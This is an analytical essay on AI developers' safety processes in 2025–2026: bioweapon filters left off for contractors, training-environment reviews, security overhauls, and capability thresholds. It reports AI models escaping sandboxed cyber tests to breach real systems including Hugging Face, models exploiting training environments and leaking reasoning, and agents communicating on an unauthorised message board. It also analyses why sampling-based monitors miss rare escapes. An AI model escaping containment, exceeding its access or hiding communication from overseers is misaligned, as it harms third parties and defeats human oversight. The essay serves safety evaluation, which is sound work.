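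Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors on these platforms talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers, which the company can use in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges during that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious activity. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

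To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people testing the model. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public. It was more concerned that there might be similar gaps it didn't know about. It also corrected its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", because that assessment had overlooked these platforms.

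When Anthropic launched the filters, it said its measures for third-party environments included guards "consistent across environments", but apparently nobody had checked whether that was true of the contractors' platforms.

The first trial had already revealed a smaller fault of the same kind. The software around the filter kept sending text for a moment after the filter raised an alarm, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should test the surrounding system as well as the filter. Even if a filter stops 95 per cent of attacks, an attacker can get around it by finding one route where it isn't running.

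Also in April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had accessed models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic had not discovered the problem itself, but it contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day.

### Two overhauls in one spring

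The month-long freeze on changes to training environments that April followed more than a year of improvements to the review process. Anthropic had started with a few automated checks after Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to cheat, and by 2026 it was reviewing every environment before and during training.

Anthropic had a backlog of environments waiting for a human decision, and had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real thinking. It traced the fault to several wrong settings and found other problems in code that had grown messy over the years. Staff used the freeze to rebuild the whole system around a common specification. The flagged environments, more than a tenth of those in use, had to pass a new review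 after being repaired.

The overhaul did not solve everything. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left bad environments in training for longer than necessary. According to August figures quoted by thezvi, leaked reasoning affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of the later models' training may have come before the rebuild, so comparing these figures isn't a clean test of it. Anthropic also admits that it has previously believed it had removed almost every source of the leak, then found more.

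The company-wide security effort began in the same month. Anthropic said it acted because its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos Preview was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using far more autonomous agents than the old controls were built for, and new computing infrastructure kept appearing. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards.

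Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify one another before communicating. Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, but Anthropic's account does not list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were. Less than a year earlier, the company had said that it met its Level 3 security standard, with more than 100 controls in place. Those controls may well have been adequate for the company as it was in 2025.

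### When the test is the hazard

The April effort left a gap in security around evaluations, and Anthropic says the effort missed "third-party evaluations above all". To measure how well a model can hack, testers ask it to break into a mock system, usually with its cyber safeguards reduced so they can see its full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from a partner's test environment, which should have been sealed but was misconfigured, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

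Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that the earliest incident dated from April, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Lowenstein counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If staff had read a random 1 per cent of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

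1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6 per cent

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the problem, reviewers would have had to read about a third of all the runs and recognise the problem when they saw it. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare faults, though it is good for estimating how often common ones occur. Relying on it became riskier as models became able to do real damage in a single run.

Anthropic started searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Amodei that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have found it. He also objected that Anthropic had withheld the logs, so outsiders could not check its claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. His criticism of the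 monitoring is hard to dispute, but Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and once it had a reason to search them, it did so and published its findings within about a week.

Tests for dangerous abilities are among the oldest safety processes that developers built early, and testers have always run them on models with fewer restrictions. That was sensible when models were weak, but when a model can attack real computers, a mistake in the set-up can turn a safety test into an attack. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asks its partners to isolate their tests, specify what the model may access, and confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for another way to finish it.

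Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that two weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic cited the cyber incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and made the change to reflect its uncertainty. An incident outside the company's own monitoring had lowered its confidence in all of that monitoring.

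### Warnings that stopped nothing

OpenAI's failure in July was larger, and its staff had more warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in the company's cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

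The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, but nobody escalated the matter. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. OpenAI let the run continue, according to CyberScoop, and stepped in only when an internal service failed on 4 July. The company then took the service offline, revoked the credentials involved and told the supplier about the flaw. Three days later it restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals.

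OpenAI had two weeks' notice from the monitoring and about six weeks' from the team's observation in May, which was plenty of time to stop a test. But a safety process needs the authority to act on its alerts, and nobody had made this kind of alert a reason to stop, so more sensitive monitoring would not have helped much.

OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, the kind of fault Anthropic's review of training environments was meant to catch. The incident suggests that such reviews are worth having, although Anthropic's own models had problems despite one.

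Some of what OpenAI had built earlier was useful afterwards. Its existing Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, and the company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI quarantined the research model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. When another model got online in September, OpenAI paused training, whereas in June it had let the run continue.

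Outside investigators saw only part of this. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so most of what is publicly known about the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything about the incident.

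### Stuck near the threshold

Anthropic's capability thresholds were supposed to mark when a danger had arrived. In practice, its models came close to the thresholds and stayed in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not show whether a model had crossed one.

How long this lasts depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose they can place a model's ability only to within a factor of k in either direction. If the threshold is M, the result is unclear from M/k to k × M, and with a doubling time of T months a developer's models need

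2 × T × log₂(k)

months to get through. METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. With T at 4, a threshold on that scale would stay in doubt for nearly ten months. Biology has no comparable scale, and the uncertainty there is probably larger. Faster growth would make the unclear period shorter, but it would also leave less time for a laboratory trial to settle the question.

Within Anthropic, the if-then commitment held despite the ambiguity, because the company applied its Level 3 safeguards to any model it couldn't clear. The filters were narrow and became cheap, and the company says it could implement the whole standard at a reasonable cost.

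The commitment worked much less well on everyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be an occasion to show other companies and governments its evidence and persuade them to act too. A company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous can't make that case strongly. (Some other developers did adopt similar filters against biological weapons, but they didn't need a crossed threshold to do so.)

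Acting as a precaution also gets harder as the required safeguards become more demanding. A developer can switch on a filter because of a suspicion, but when its test results are unclear, it is much less likely to accept protections that would slow all its research or to ask a government for help it can't get any other way. An if-then commitment with vague tests is therefore most dependable when the safeguard is easy to adopt.

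By August Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reports. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was vague, and more exact wording could make the threshold easier to apply, but outsiders see Anthropic changing it just as its models appear to have reached the old one.

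thezvi has stopped taking thresholds literally. He expects a developer to rewrite one if crossing it looks harmless, and to act as if a model has crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about which models to release. On this view the companies are relying on their judgement at the time, and the commitments were meant to make that unnecessary.

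### More to check every month

Growth in AI makes mistakes in a safety process more dangerous and gives the process more to cover. Developers with better models create more training environments, run more agents and connect them to more systems, all of which need checking. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board around the time of the attack.

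Suppose a team has 100 items to review in its first month, and the number doubles every four months. The team can review 200 a month, twice what it needs, and increases its capacity by 10 per cent every month. The load catches up when

100 × 2^(t/4) = 200 × 1.1^t

which gives t = 8.9, or about nine months.

| Month | Items to review | Capacity | Share left unreviewed that month |
|---|---|---|---|
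| 0 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 6 | 283 | 354 | None |
| 9 | 476 | 472 | 1% |
| 12 | 800 | 628 | 22% |
| 24 | 6,400 | 1,970 | 69% |

Growth of 10 per cent a month is a generous assumption for the team, since it means tripling in a year, and few companies could train reviewers that quickly. For most of the first year everything looks fine. If the harm from a missed item also doubles every four months, each item missed at month 12 does eight times as much harm as it would have done at the start.

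Doubling the starting capacity to 400 delays the crossing by only another nine months. Slowing the growth of the load has a much bigger effect. If the number of items doubled every six months instead of every four, the original team would keep up for almost three years. So would a team that could raise its own growth rate by a few percentage points a month, most obviously through automation.

Automation helps only to the extent that it can settle cases without people. Anthropic uses Claude to monitor much of its employees' use of AI agents, but researchers read only about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. A second automated stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. As the number of alarms grows, a company must either hire more people to read them or accept that more genuine ones will be discarded.

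The example fits the review of training environments almost exactly and Anthropic's explanation for its security effort fairly well, but it doesn't fit every case. The filters were off on the contractors' platforms from the first day, and an ordinary check would have found this however fast AI was improving. Growth probably made that mistake larger by adding traffic, but it didn't cause it. At OpenAI, too many messages may have been part of the problem, but a team had already seen the important fact and nothing came of it.

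### What was still useful a year later

General abilities, which would be useful against almost any danger, held up best. Anthropic could retrain a filter from a new set of written rules in a few weeks because it had already done so several times. It could also search old transcripts, cut off access quickly and move 150 engineers to an urgent problem.

Specific controls went out of date. Within about a year of launching Level 3, Anthropic had replaced the original filter design, rebuilt the review of training environments and changed the wording of a threshold. Test environments with a single layer of isolation remained in use until a model got onto the internet. In the cost inequality, f, the share of early work that still fits, was high for people and routines and much lower for particular designs, roughly as Ord's distinction would predict. The early designs were still useful, because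 staff learned how to build the later filters by building the first ones.

The early work also focused on a different danger from the one that arose. Anthropic's most thoroughly tested safeguard was against biological weapons, but the serious incidents of 2026 involved computer attacks, some of them carried out by its own models. Anthropic (2026) also describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for cyberattacks. thezvi finds it odd that the company's August report still left cyberattacks out of the main dangers it assessed. A company that planned only for the dangers it had named would have been poorly prepared, which is an argument for spending some of the money on general capacity.

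Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders who have looked closely have not always agreed with them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A count of known failures is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches hard for faults and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither.

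There is also no good way to know what would have happened without the early work. Anthropic suspects that its reviews of training environments prevented more severe incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and the experiment showed that such environments can do harm, but not how much harm the reviews prevented.

The contractors' platforms come closest to a comparison group for the biological weapons filters. For 11 months, about 50,000 people could use Claude there without the filters, and Anthropic found no clear misuse. They were using it at work, mostly in short conversations, so they may not have behaved like the public. But if hardly anyone in a group that size tried to misuse the model, the absence of known attacks among other users is weak evidence of how many attacks the filters have stopped.
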